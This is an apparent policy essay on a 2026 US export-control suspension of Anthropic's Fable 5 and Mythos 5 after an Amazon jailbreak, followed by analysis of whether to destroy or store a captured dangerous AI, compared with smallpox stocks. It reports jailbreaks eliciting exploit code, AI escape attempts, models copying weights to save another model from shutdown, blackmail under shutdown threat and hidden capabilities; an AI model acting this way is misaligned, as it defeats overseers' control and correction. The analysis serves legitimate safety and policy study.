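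The White House was slow to settle on a policy. In late May it invited AI executives to an apparent signing of an executive order, then abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its release, while some in the industry wanted 14. The version President Trump signed on 2 June allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

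The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary. Officials had 60 days to work out the details, so the scheme did not yet exist when Anthropic released its new models a week after the signing.

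Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. If the safeguards failed badly enough, any customer could have used the hacking skills of Mythos 5.

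Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the release. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch days earlier. But *Suspending Fable 5 access* cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. Both could be true if different parts of the government gave the company different answers.

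### The order of 12 June

Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials, although people familiar with the matter said his concerns were about frontier models in general.

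At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a directive from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A person close to the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive did not give specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

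Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

### How access returned

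A US official told the Financial Times early on that patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off, and Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington over the weekend. Security experts expected a fix to take weeks and warned that someone might then find another jailbreak.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had made "significant progress", and the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 came back first although it was the less protected model. It had a short list of known users whom officials could approve one by one. Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so that model depended far more on its safeguards.

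The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services got it back soon afterwards. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The new classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding, and some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions about biology.

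The company also made four broader commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- rapid warnings about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help with a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic says it was already doing some of this work, but it still promised much more than a repair to one safeguard.

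### How sound the decision was

The government has not published its evidence, so accounts of its reasons rely on officials' remarks and press reports. According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon's report made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5. That worry would explain why officials chose a law meant to keep technology away from foreigners.

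A careful official could have defended a short pause. On that Friday afternoon, the government may not have known how broadly Amazon's technique worked, and a broader version might have exposed the abilities that Anthropic kept from the public. As the earlier example of a one-in-six chance of a real threat showed, officials don't need to be anywhere near certain to pause a single model.

US officials needed to show Anthropic the report behind their order, so that the company could test the technique at once and tell them how serious it was. Instead, Anthropic had to work out which report it was. By the time of its statement that evening, it had reviewed a report that it believed was the right one and concluded that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability.

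Anthropic later repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all eight succeeded. One was Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI, which weakens any concern about what China could learn from this jailbreak. This is the strongest evidence against the order, though Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result.

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. The government could still reply that strong safeguards can have a serious flaw, and that Amazon had found one. Anthropic says that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that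 Amazon's technique unblocked only requests of this kind.

The order was also broader than the problem required. Officials could have ordered Anthropic to block the technique within a few days, or to restrict cybersecurity requests until it had done so. Instead, they took away a model that people were using for all kinds of other work, and took Mythos 5 from organisations that were using it to find and fix their own weaknesses. The ban on foreign employees may also have kept some of the people who knew the safeguards best from helping to repair them.

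Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling a model for every narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agreed that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. She said the government should expect OpenAI's and Google's models to have similar capabilities.

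The order did not cover those models. The omission looked especially bad because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. The administration called the order a national security measure unrelated to that dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promptly cited the episode as proof that he had been right to remove the company from his department.

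How the government treated OpenAI two weeks later makes favouritism a less convincing explanation. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, and waited until July for permission to release them widely.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| What it did | Issued a binding order | Made a request |
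| Who could use the models meanwhile | No customers; then some US organisations, for Mythos 5 only | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Time until it allowed a general release | 18 days | About 12 days |

The government was wary of powerful models from both companies, but it was much harsher with Anthropic. Timing may be part of the reason, since officials could ask OpenAI to delay a launch but could only ask Anthropic to reverse one that had already happened. Timing doesn't explain why they left GPT-5.5 alone, if it could do what had alarmed them in Fable 5.

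The order hurt America's allies. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, and after the order it was still assessing what the directive meant for its citizens, which suggests that Washington gave it little or no notice. Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to the task because they cut off allies just when those allies were supposed to be using the model for cyber defence. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that when Washington limits access, other countries have a strong reason to build their own frontier models or turn to another supplier.

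The decision rates best on reversibility. Officials named a possible fix within days, approved some users before others and lifted the controls once the fix was in place. But they offered to lift the controls anonymously and in private talks. A smaller company that couldn't fly a team to Washington, or didn't have Amazon, Google and Microsoft as partners, might have waited longer.

Some of the trouble arose because there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government would be unwise to rely on a scale that developers wrote for themselves, but having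 one in June would at least have let officials explain what they thought was wrong.

### The unpublished review framework

After June, companies had good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

In late July, days before the framework was due, nobody outside the talks knew exactly how the reviews would work or what counted as a frontier model, as Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House was still keeping it secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning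 Center for American Progress, wrote *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) for the legal website Lawfare. He asks which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain, because its early access to American models depends on the developers' consent.

Conner calls the arrangement "de facto licensing" in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that the government now sets standards, influences who gets early access and tells companies when they may release a model. The order against Anthropic adds an implicit threat to every later request. Secrecy also makes abuse easier, he writes. In one of his hypothetical examples, the administration secretly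 gives the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats.

The criticism also comes from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, presents the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of the author's argument, made as soon as Trump signed the June order, that the order would work as an involuntary approval system.

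Conner also says the June directive starkly contradicts the executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing. The contradiction is less clear legally. The clause he quotes only prevents officials from reading that section of the order as authority for a licensing system. Another clause leaves departments' existing legal powers untouched, and the Commerce Department used one of those. Just Security, a legal website, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in a statute. But OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no permit rule to challenge. Through such requests, the government can get much of the effect of a licence without having to defend one in court.

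Anthropic and Conner both think the government should have some power over AI models, and their main complaint is that officials used such a power before anyone had written rules for it. In its June statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a clear and fair process set out in law. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

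### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The next steps relied on the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official name for AI. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz), the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

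The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. They met officials on 3 December and set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each is to have a team and an outside auditor in place, and they are to announce a process for preventing models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

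These controls address the summer's escapes and break-ins better than they do the dispute over Fable 5. An auditor might have helped in June by giving the government an independent opinion of the jailbreak. But none of the reported commitments specifies how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in, or how a company can contest the decision.

That task may fall to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). No one from the Commerce Department, which issued the June order and houses CAISI, is among the four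 leaders. Clayton's appointment gives a prominent role to the intelligence agencies, which had sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models (Outlook India, *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*).

The Force must report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's role in overseeing it. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will also review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers. In June the government apparently learned of the jailbreak from another company and then used an export law to respond. A good report could replace that improvisation with a procedure, but it could also just make the next improvised order easier to issue. Clayton's first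 public remarks stressed the danger of America not being first, which does not suggest that he is keen on long restrictions on American models.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate its cases involving AI and deal with the Super Intelligence Force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's concerns include misuse by foreign states and criminals. It will also advise on new laws.

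### Why the government stopped at restriction

As Anthropic described it, the directive restricted who could use the models but did not require the company to delete the weights or hand them over. Officials had practical reasons not to demand more. Export controls gave them no power to order either step, and Anthropic complied within hours, so they had no need to consider stronger measures. The government also wanted such models used for defense. The June executive order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

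In a similar case, the US government would probably act fast again, on incomplete evidence and under whichever law was easiest to use, and then negotiate. It may not need to act so abruptly, because companies now have a strong incentive to show officials their models first, as Google did before it launched Gemini 4 Carbon in November. However, this prediction is based on how one administration treated a company it was already fighting.

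The case was also easier than another might be. Officials feared what people would do with Fable 5, and the model was not acting on its own. Anthropic had not published the weights, so it still controlled access, and it wanted to stay in business. If the model had been attacking power stations by itself, officials would have been under much more pressure to destroy it. The weights were still intact on 30 June, and the Commerce Department could undo its order by lifting the controls.

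## Destroying the system or keeping it for study

The US government never had to decide whether to destroy the weights of Fable 5, because it found the model acceptable once Anthropic had improved the safeguards. Officials who have contained a more dangerous system will have to make that decision by weighing the risk that a stored copy escapes against the risk that destroying it leaves them less prepared for the next system of its kind.

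### The case for study

The simplest reason to keep a dangerous system is that nobody yet knows how it became dangerous. One participant in the forum thread *On model weight preservation* argued that people may still need to study misaligned models, whose goals conflict with their makers' intentions, to understand how they arise. Researchers who have the weights as well as the logs can examine the model's internal activity and compare the model with copies saved earlier in training to see when the dangerous behaviour first appeared.

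Studying the system could also help a government stop the next one. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that a developer can use a few examples of escape attempts to prevent later ones, and that a model's chances of escape will probably fall once its developer has caught it even a few times. A government could test a new monitor against the captured system before relying on it elsewhere. It could also let the system attack a copy of a power company's network, then fix the weaknesses it exploited.

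But much of this value is in the records, which a government can keep after it deletes the weights. METR drew its conclusions about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from transcripts, messages and files. Officials could often test networks with another developer's model of similar ability. The weights are therefore most valuable when the system is much more capable than any other or has a fault that nobody has seen before.

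The system might also mislead the people who study it. In his essay *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues that current testing before release is close to worthless, partly because a capable model can hide what it can do. A model kept for study could do the same. Researchers can look for signs of deception in its internal activity, but they can't yet interpret that activity well enough to rule deception out.

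Another argument for keeping dangerous systems is that it could improve how they behave before anyone catches them. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* argues that a system expecting deletion has little to lose by trying to escape. If developers promised to archive cooperative systems and reward them later, some systems would have a reason to help with safety research instead. This would work best with a system that could get most of what it wanted from few resources, such as one that only wanted a particular number in its memory to stay at its maximum. The post concedes that the necessary conditions probably won't all hold at once, but argues that storage costs almost nothing.

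Commenters on the post objected that a system that knows its original is stored on a disk could build a second AI to take over and then release the original. They also warned that a different hostile AI could win the help of archived systems by promising to revive them. Another commenter replied that archived systems would normally want humans to stay in control, since humans would have to survive to keep their promise to those systems. That reply fails if the hostile AI can make a more believable offer.

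Guive's *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* discusses nearly the opposite approach, in which developers would commit to deleting a model and watch what it did. A model that secretly had long-term goals in conflict with human interests would have to negotiate or try to escape before it was deleted. Guive would allow some study before the deletion, but warns that this could make the experiment less valid. A government can't credibly use both methods on the same system, because a threat to delete it undermines a promise to preserve it.

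Neither method helps officials much if they already have the system in a vault, because the system has already shown what it would do. Both methods are more useful as general policies, since later systems may learn from public records how governments treated earlier ones.

### The case for destruction

Haggstrom imagines a company that releases a model and later discovers that the model's abilities in biological weapons, hacking or self-improvement make it extremely dangerous. He says the company must be able to shut the model down at once, and suggests filling the sprinklers in its data centres with petrol. He thinks keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless if the danger is severe enough, because an outsider might steal them, or the AI or "one of its cousins" might copy them out.

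Related models might plausibly try to rescue a stored system. Fortune (2026) reports on experiments by researchers at two Californian universities in which all seven models tested acted to save another model from shutdown, using methods that included copying its weights elsewhere. The models were on a computer with the necessary access, so the experiments do not show that any model could remove a system from an offline vault, but they do show why a government should not let AI agents administer the vault or guard the network around it.

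In reply to Haggstrom, the forum participant suggested storing the weights offline and in isolation, as laboratories store smallpox. The weights would be etched on quartz glass, encrypted with a difficult key and buried under heavy stone. Haggstrom accepted that this might make sense in some circumstances, but he still thought developers should weigh the risks case by case rather than promise in advance to preserve everything.

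Burying the weights protects fairly well against theft and escape, but it also prevents anyone from studying them. Researchers can learn something from the file without running it, more by running one copy on an isolated machine without tools, and probably most by letting the system act in a realistic simulated network. The risk rises with each step, as AISI found when its test agents acted against real people.

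Government officials who say they are keeping the system for defence may be tempted to use it to break into a rival's networks or spy on their own citizens. In the published constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave, Anthropic wants Claude to treat people who steal its weights, or a group inside the company that bypasses official processes, as having no legitimate authority. But nobody could count on a captured system to respond this way, and anyone with the weights could retrain it to obey. A better precaution is to give the encrypted weights to one agency and the key to another, with outside inspectors watching both, though this would fail if the two agencies agreed to cheat.

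A system under study could also manipulate the researchers. Haggstrom points to Anthropic's experiments, in which models facing shutdown in simulations tried to blackmail people. A captive system might instead offer a researcher a cure for a sick child, or persuade an anxious general that only it could stop a foreign attack. A laboratory can rotate its staff, allow only written questions on approved subjects, and have a second team check the answers. These restrictions make manipulation harder but limit what the researchers can learn.

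### Weighing one risk against the other

A simple model can show what this choice depends on. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Let:

- r be the chance that others build an equivalent system
- q be the chance that, if they do, their system causes a catastrophe
- d be the share of that risk that studying the captured system would remove
- p be the chance that the retained copy causes a catastrophe

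If the government deletes its copy, the chance of a catastrophe is r × q. If it keeps the copy, the risk from other people's systems falls to r × q × (1 − d), but the government adds its own risk, p. Assuming that the two catastrophes would be equally bad, it should keep the copy when:

r × q × d > p

Suppose that q is 5% and d is 20%. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 such cases, depending on how likely others are to build an equivalent system:

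| | r = 80% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Others build an equivalent system | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Their system causes a catastrophe if the government has deleted its copy | 400 | 100 |
| Their system causes a catastrophe if the government has studied its copy | 320 | 80 |
| Catastrophes that study prevents | 80 | 20 |
| Highest acceptable value of p | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The case for keeping the system is stronger when others are likely to build one too. If competitors are only months behind, the government will soon need what it could learn from studying the system. Deletion might remove most of the danger if the system came from a breakthrough that nobody else is likely to repeat, but officials will probably be most reluctant to delete a system that nobody else has.

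An effective ban on building such systems would also lower r, and with it the benefit of keeping a captured system. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence, argues that governments could enforce a ban because frontier AI still needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips. A government that supports a worldwide ban should therefore be more willing than others to destroy its own copy.

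The total risk also grows with the length of storage. If the annual risk from the copy is 0.1%, the total reaches the 0.2% limit after two years and the 0.8% limit after about eight. Researchers would probably make their most useful discoveries early, while the risk continues for as long as the copy exists. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping dangerous weights offline until a fixed date and then deleting them. This is a good default, as long as officials need new reasons to extend the date.

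The model treats the catastrophes as equally bad, but if the captured system could do twice as much damage as anyone else's, the limits on p would halve. It leaves out the possibility that study might raise r if someone leaked the findings to a rival. It also leaves out what the government may gain from using the system, and the system's own interests, which might count. Finally, it assumes that no other copies exist, which officials may be unable to confirm.

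The model's biggest weakness is that nobody could measure p accurately enough to tell 0.2% from 0.8%. Officials can still use it to test the arguments they hear. A laboratory that wants to keep the weights should be able to name the questions it expects to answer and explain why it couldn't answer them with the logs or another AI model. If it can't, d is close to zero and so is the acceptable risk.

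### The value of waiting

Officials who are unsure whether to destroy a system may want to store it for now, since they can still delete it later but can't study it once it is deleted. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action. The OECD credits the idea to two 1974 works, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by the French economist Claude Henry.

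Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) is about the natural environment. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back if it later discovers that the valley was precious, but a government that waits can still build the dam. Governments should therefore sometimes delay a dam that looks worthwhile on average, because they may learn something that changes the decision. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

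The same reasoning can apply to the weights, again with invented numbers. Suppose full study of the system would gain 4 units if researchers can contain it and lose 6 if they can't, and officials think the two are equally likely. Committing to study now has an expected value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so deletion, with a value of 0, looks better. But suppose officials could seal the weights for six months to find out whether containment works. They would then study the system only if it did, which gives an expected value of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Sealing the weights is the best choice as long as the expected loss from storing them is less than 2 units.

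Waiting has this value only if officials can learn something in the meantime. They might test the laboratory with weaker models, finish analysing the logs or see whether competitors' systems develop the same fault. If they lock the weights away and reconsider every few years with no new information, they accept the risk of storage without gaining anything from it.

The dam example is also simpler than the AI case because only one of its choices is irreversible. With a captured AI system, the government may be unable to undo either a deletion or an escape.

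Deleting an AI system doesn't necessarily prevent anyone from building a similar one. One commenter on *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* pointed out that if training is deterministic, so that the same steps always give the same result, storing the training code and setup is enough to recreate the system. Developers usually can't repeat a large training run exactly, and a rebuilt model might lack the fault that researchers wanted to understand. Even so, developers could recover most of the deleted system's abilities within months.

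An escape might also be reversible if somebody notices it at once, as AISI did with its test agents. Once the system has copied itself to machines around the world, people may never find every copy, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no one to correct the mistake. The worst result of keeping the system is therefore harder to reverse than the worst result of deleting it. The value of waiting is a reason to keep a sealed copy while the chance of escape is very small, but not to run the system in a laboratory that might lose control of it.

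### The smallpox stocks

Governments have had a similar argument about smallpox since the 1980s. The disease killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists*, and roughly 30% of those who caught it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the last human case resulted from a laboratory accident in Britain in 1978. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, made up of the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated.

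The Assembly also directed countries to destroy their stocks of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, except at one American and one Soviet centre. The virologist Grant McFadden writes in *Killing a Killer* (2010) that all known stocks were transferred to these two countries in 1983, and that people tacitly expected the virus to eventually be destroyed. It is still held at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

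WHO originally planned to destroy the last stocks in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that pressure from the United States and other developed countries, which wanted to continue research in case the disease returned, delayed the plan. Later deadlines fared no better:

| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | To destroy the stocks on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | To postpone destruction so that research with live virus could continue |
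| 2005 | Not to destroy the stocks yet |
| 2007 | To hold a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | That the stocks should still be destroyed, but without a date; to discuss it again in 2014 |
| 2016 | To discuss it again in 2019 |
| 2024 | To endorse keeping the virus, with a review by 2029 |

#### What each side argued

The United States and Russia, which hold the smallpox virus, have been the leading advocates of keeping it. At the 2011 World Health Assembly, Iran led the opposition to a plan that both countries supported, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*. The compromise postponed the decision for three years. A custodian can also decline to act, as when the United States announced in 2001 that it was postponing destruction.

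The main argument for keeping the smallpox virus is that scientists need it to develop medicines and tests. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in 2018 most of the organization's expert advisers thought live virus was not needed to develop safer vaccines, except in studies already approved. They disagreed about whether it was needed for diagnostic tests, but most thought it was still needed for antiviral drugs. The United States had approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, that July, and the advisers wanted a second that worked differently.

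Their caution now looks reasonable. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) notes that early data from patients with mpox, a related disease, showed resistance to tecovirimat in rare cases that needed long treatment. The research has produced benefits, and countries used some of its results when mpox spread around the world from 2022.

The purpose of keeping the virus has also widened. The Assembly postponed destruction in 1999 to allow research on smallpox. When it endorsed retention in 2024, the stated aims included preventing and responding to mpox, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. Each new use may be worthwhile, but a government that keeps an AI system for one investigation should expect someone to find another reason to keep it before that investigation ends.

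Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox virus say the important work is done. In 2011, *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argued that researchers had largely completed the WHO-approved research agenda. It also warned that terrorists or hostile states might use the American and Russian stocks to justify their own weapons. If the two countries destroyed the stocks, it said, everyone would know any new case was deliberate.

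A discovery in June 2014 weakened that last claim. Staff at an American government laboratory found 16 decades-old vials that were labeled as variola or suspected of containing it. Tests showed that six held live virus, including a previously unknown strain. After analysis, the specimens were destroyed in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. A country with an official stock had lost track of other vials for decades, so a future case might come from an accident with a forgotten sample.

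The Soviet Union was one of the official custodians of smallpox, and its military had secretly turned the virus into a weapon and stockpiled it. According to McFadden, the revelation spread mistrust and hardened the division between the two camps. Supporters of destruction could cite it as proof that a holder may misuse a dangerous stock. Their opponents could reply that undeclared virus might still exist, so other countries should keep studying it. The discovery of a secret AI programme would probably give both sides an argument in the same way.

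Inspections have reduced the danger from the declared smallpox stocks. WHO teams visit both repositories every two years. An inspection in Atlanta in spring 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction, although WHO asked for a plan to make other improvements. Inspectors can check how well a laboratory guards its declared vials, but they can't check whether other vials exist.

#### When destruction stopped being final

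For a long time, both sides could assume that destroying every sample would be the end of smallpox. That became harder to believe in January 2018, when Noyce, Lederman and Evans reported in *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments* (2018) that they had made a live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a close relative of variola, and the team believed this was the first complete synthesis of any poxvirus. In a later article, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans acknowledged that someone could use the same approach to make smallpox. They concluded that synthetic biology undermines the strategy of securing a dangerous agent by locking up known stocks.

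*Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* goes further and calls the proposed destruction "pointless", because hidden samples may exist and laboratories could recreate the virus. That is too strong. Synthesis means that destroying the two stocks would no longer guarantee the end of the virus, but it would still prevent a theft or accident at those sites, and most potential attackers lack the skill to make the virus from scratch.

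McFadden's timeline shows that scientists published a genome of variola, the smallpox virus, in 1993, so destroying the stocks in 1996 would have left the sequence available in libraries around the world. *Smallpox eradication*, by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, claims instead that destroying the stocks in 1996 would have prevented the risk of synthesis, because nobody had yet sequenced the virus.

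Publishing the horsepox work was controversial. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* argues that publication removed obstacles for anyone trying to make smallpox, because the team explained how it had overcome technical problems. A government that studies a captured AI system will also have to decide whether to publish its findings. A detailed report on how the system escaped its controls could help developers prevent another escape, but it could also help someone cause one.

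The synthesis also led governments to pay more attention to the materials needed for such work. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the US government and companies that make DNA to order began considering how to strengthen their checks on customers' orders. WHO forbids laboratories other than the two repositories from holding more than 20% of the variola genome. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be controls on the chips and data centres that developers need to train a replacement.

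### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments' handling of the smallpox virus suggests that they find it easier to postpone destroying a stock than to destroy it, and that a stock can remain secure for decades, but both lessons may be misleading for AI.

The virus has almost no legitimate use outside a few kinds of medical research. A captured AI system might be worth billions to its owner and a great deal to an army or intelligence agency. Many more people would press to run it, often for reasons that have nothing to do with study.

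Unlike a virus, an AI system could also learn what its keepers want and offer it to them. Scientists at the two repositories have to worry about leaks, needlestick injuries and theft, but people studying an AI system would have to worry about what it told them too. Decades of good biosafety inspections are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory could safely question a captive AI.

The smallpox virus is as dangerous now as it was in 1980, and perhaps more so because most people no longer have any immunity. A captured AI system, by contrast, may be the most capable hacking system in the world today and ordinary next year. Once freely available models can do the same things, theft of the stored copy adds little danger, unless the system has unusual goals or abilities the others lack. The copy also becomes less useful for preparing defences. If open models stay only a few months behind, the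 first year will be the hardest for a government, because the copy will be both most useful and most dangerous then.

After eradicating smallpox, governments had to decide whether to destroy the remaining virus or keep it for study, and they have postponed destroying it for decades. Companies would still be building new AI systems while officials argued about the captured one, so studying it would be more urgent than studying smallpox has been, and decades of delay would be much harder to justify.

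### The interests of the system

Some people think that deleting the system could wrong it. This is possible only if the system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Nobody has established that any AI model has such interests or experiences, and scientists do not agree on how to test for them.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave four reasons: some models behave badly in tests when they face replacement, some users are attached to old models, researchers may want to study them, and, "most speculatively", the models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes the model's moral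 status as "deeply uncertain". The company also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on those preferences.

Haggstrom agrees that some precaution about AI welfare is reasonable, but he rejects the argument about bad behaviour. He says that if people have to adopt a policy because the opposite policy might provoke an AI into doing something dangerous, they should not have built and released that AI. He is right that this would be a terrible position to be in. But a government that discovers such a system is already in that position, so it can't dismiss the system's likely reaction merely because the developer should have been more careful.

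Because of the promise, officials who learn that a released Anthropic model is dangerous will probably find that its weights still exist, even if the company retired it years earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, supports the policy but points out that it lasts only as long as the company. He suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic closes. Whoever took them over would need security good enough for the most dangerous model in the collection.

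The system may have interests, which is a good reason not to delete it casually, since storing an ordinary model costs little and leaves open the chance to treat it better later. But those possible interests are a weak reason to accept a real risk of mass death, because the people at risk certainly have interests too. Keeping a sealed copy would usually protect both the people and the system. Running the system for study might not, because if it can suffer, thousands of tests that threaten it with shutdown could be worse for it than storage or deletion.

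## What to do when a rival state has the system

If the system belongs to a rival state, officials have no weights to delete or study. They can try to steal a copy, sabotage the system, build one as powerful, or negotiate. These choices can interfere with one another. For example, a spy inside the rival's network needs to stay hidden, and sabotage may give her away. If the rival discovers the spying or the sabotage, talks will probably suffer.

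A government's options depend largely on whether the rival has finished the system. There are fewer ways to stop a finished system, because a file of weights is harder to find and disable than a large data centre. The government will also have less guidance, because most published work on this problem concerns unfinished systems.

### What players recommended in Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise begins before the rival has built AGI. Players learn from American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building it within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support, because it has passed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI.

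RAND ran the scenario six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith report that players had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's claim were technically believable. The players often recommended helping American developers with investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

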